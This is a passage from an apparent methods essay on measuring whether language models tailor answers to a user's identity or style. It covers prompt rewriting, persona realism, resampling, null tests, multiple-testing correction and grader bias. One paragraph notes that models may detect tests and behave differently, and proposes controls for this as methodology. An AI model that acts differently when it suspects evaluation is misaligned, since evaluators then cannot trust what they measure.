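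Removing cues can also damage a question. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) counts deleting a critical term as an error when a model rewrites prompts to remove the user's identity. One of its examples is a question about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. "Jewish" might look like a cue to the user's identity, but removing it would change the question.

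*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice. The method was developed for models that score answers, but it could work for questions too. A model would rewrite a plain question in another style, then rewrite the result in plain style, and researchers would compare the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original. Any unintended change the model makes every time, such as tidying the grammar, would then affect both rewrites equally.

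The method assumes that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effects add to the effect of the style. The first assumption may fail here, because making a question more colourful probably adds more content than making it plain does. The second rewrite is still a useful check, because if the model answers the twice-rewritten plain question differently from the original, the rewriting has probably changed the question's meaning. Reber and colleagues also found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote text, so researchers who want to use typos as a cue should add them afterwards with a simple program.

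### Other ways to get a false result

Rewrites can preserve a message's meaning and still caricature its writer. Those in *PersonaFactory* used greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real users do. A model may not be a good judge of this. When one model was asked which of two messages seemed more like one a real person had typed, it chose the rewrite in 67.6% of cases and the real message in 17.6%. Limiting each rewrite to two markers such as slang or emoji made the rewrites more natural, but the comparison with human answers avoids the problem entirely because people write the messages for it.

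Different cues to the same group can have different effects, so a few messages can't represent a whole group. The researchers should use messages by many writers and pair each message with only a few questions. To estimate the uncertainty in β, they should resample the writers as well as the questions, so that one unusual writer can't produce a significant result.

Random variation can look like an effect of style. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. In a test of persona conditioning, researchers could split one group's messages randomly in half and check that they find no difference between the halves. The paper also resamples whole questions, because answers to several paraphrases of one question aren't independent. Miller gives an example in which allowing for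 related questions made the standard error three times as large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that pairing and averaging repeated answers can reduce a standard error of about 4 points to 1 or 2.

Testing many combinations also produces false positives. Four models, five styles and six subjects make 120 comparisons, of which about six would pass the 5% threshold by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models aren't significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers should choose one main result in advance, preferably β for all questions together, and correct the other results for multiple tests. They should also decide in advance how small β must be to count as no resemblance. Otherwise they might take a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none.

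If a model grades free-text answers, the grader might itself react to the user's style. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids a similar problem by scoring the answers to two prompts as if both had replied to the same prompt. A test of the account could do the same by showing the grader the plain question with both answers. Multiple-choice questions need no grader, but the options should all be in the same neutral style. If one option sounds like the user's writing, a model could choose it just by copying the user's vocabulary.

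Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The effect would cancel out if they detected tests equally often in both styles, but a polished quiz question may look more like a test than a hurried one. The researchers could put each question in its own conversation, after an ordinary request like the parcel complaint, and phrase some questions as a curious user would. They could also repeat the analysis after excluding conversations in which the model mentions a test. This would help only partly, because a model can react to a test without mentioning it.

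### What the tests require

Anyone with a chat interface can try the rewriting, third-person and no-opinion tests on a small scale, after turning off memory and custom instructions. An API is more practical for asking hundreds of questions repeatedly. Some APIs also provide token probabilities, which let researchers measure m without asking the same question many times.

The base-model test needs both an assistant model and the base model it came from, which usually means using an open model. The ablation test needs access to activations, so only the developer can run it on a closed commercial model. Researchers could run all the tests on an open model, then use commercial models to repeat the tests that need only prompts and answers. Matching results would make the same mechanism plausible in the commercial models, but wouldn't test it there directly.

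The comparison with real people doesn't require access to the model's activations, so outside researchers could test whether a commercial model answers the way people similar to its user would. They couldn't show that an internal representation of the user was the cause.
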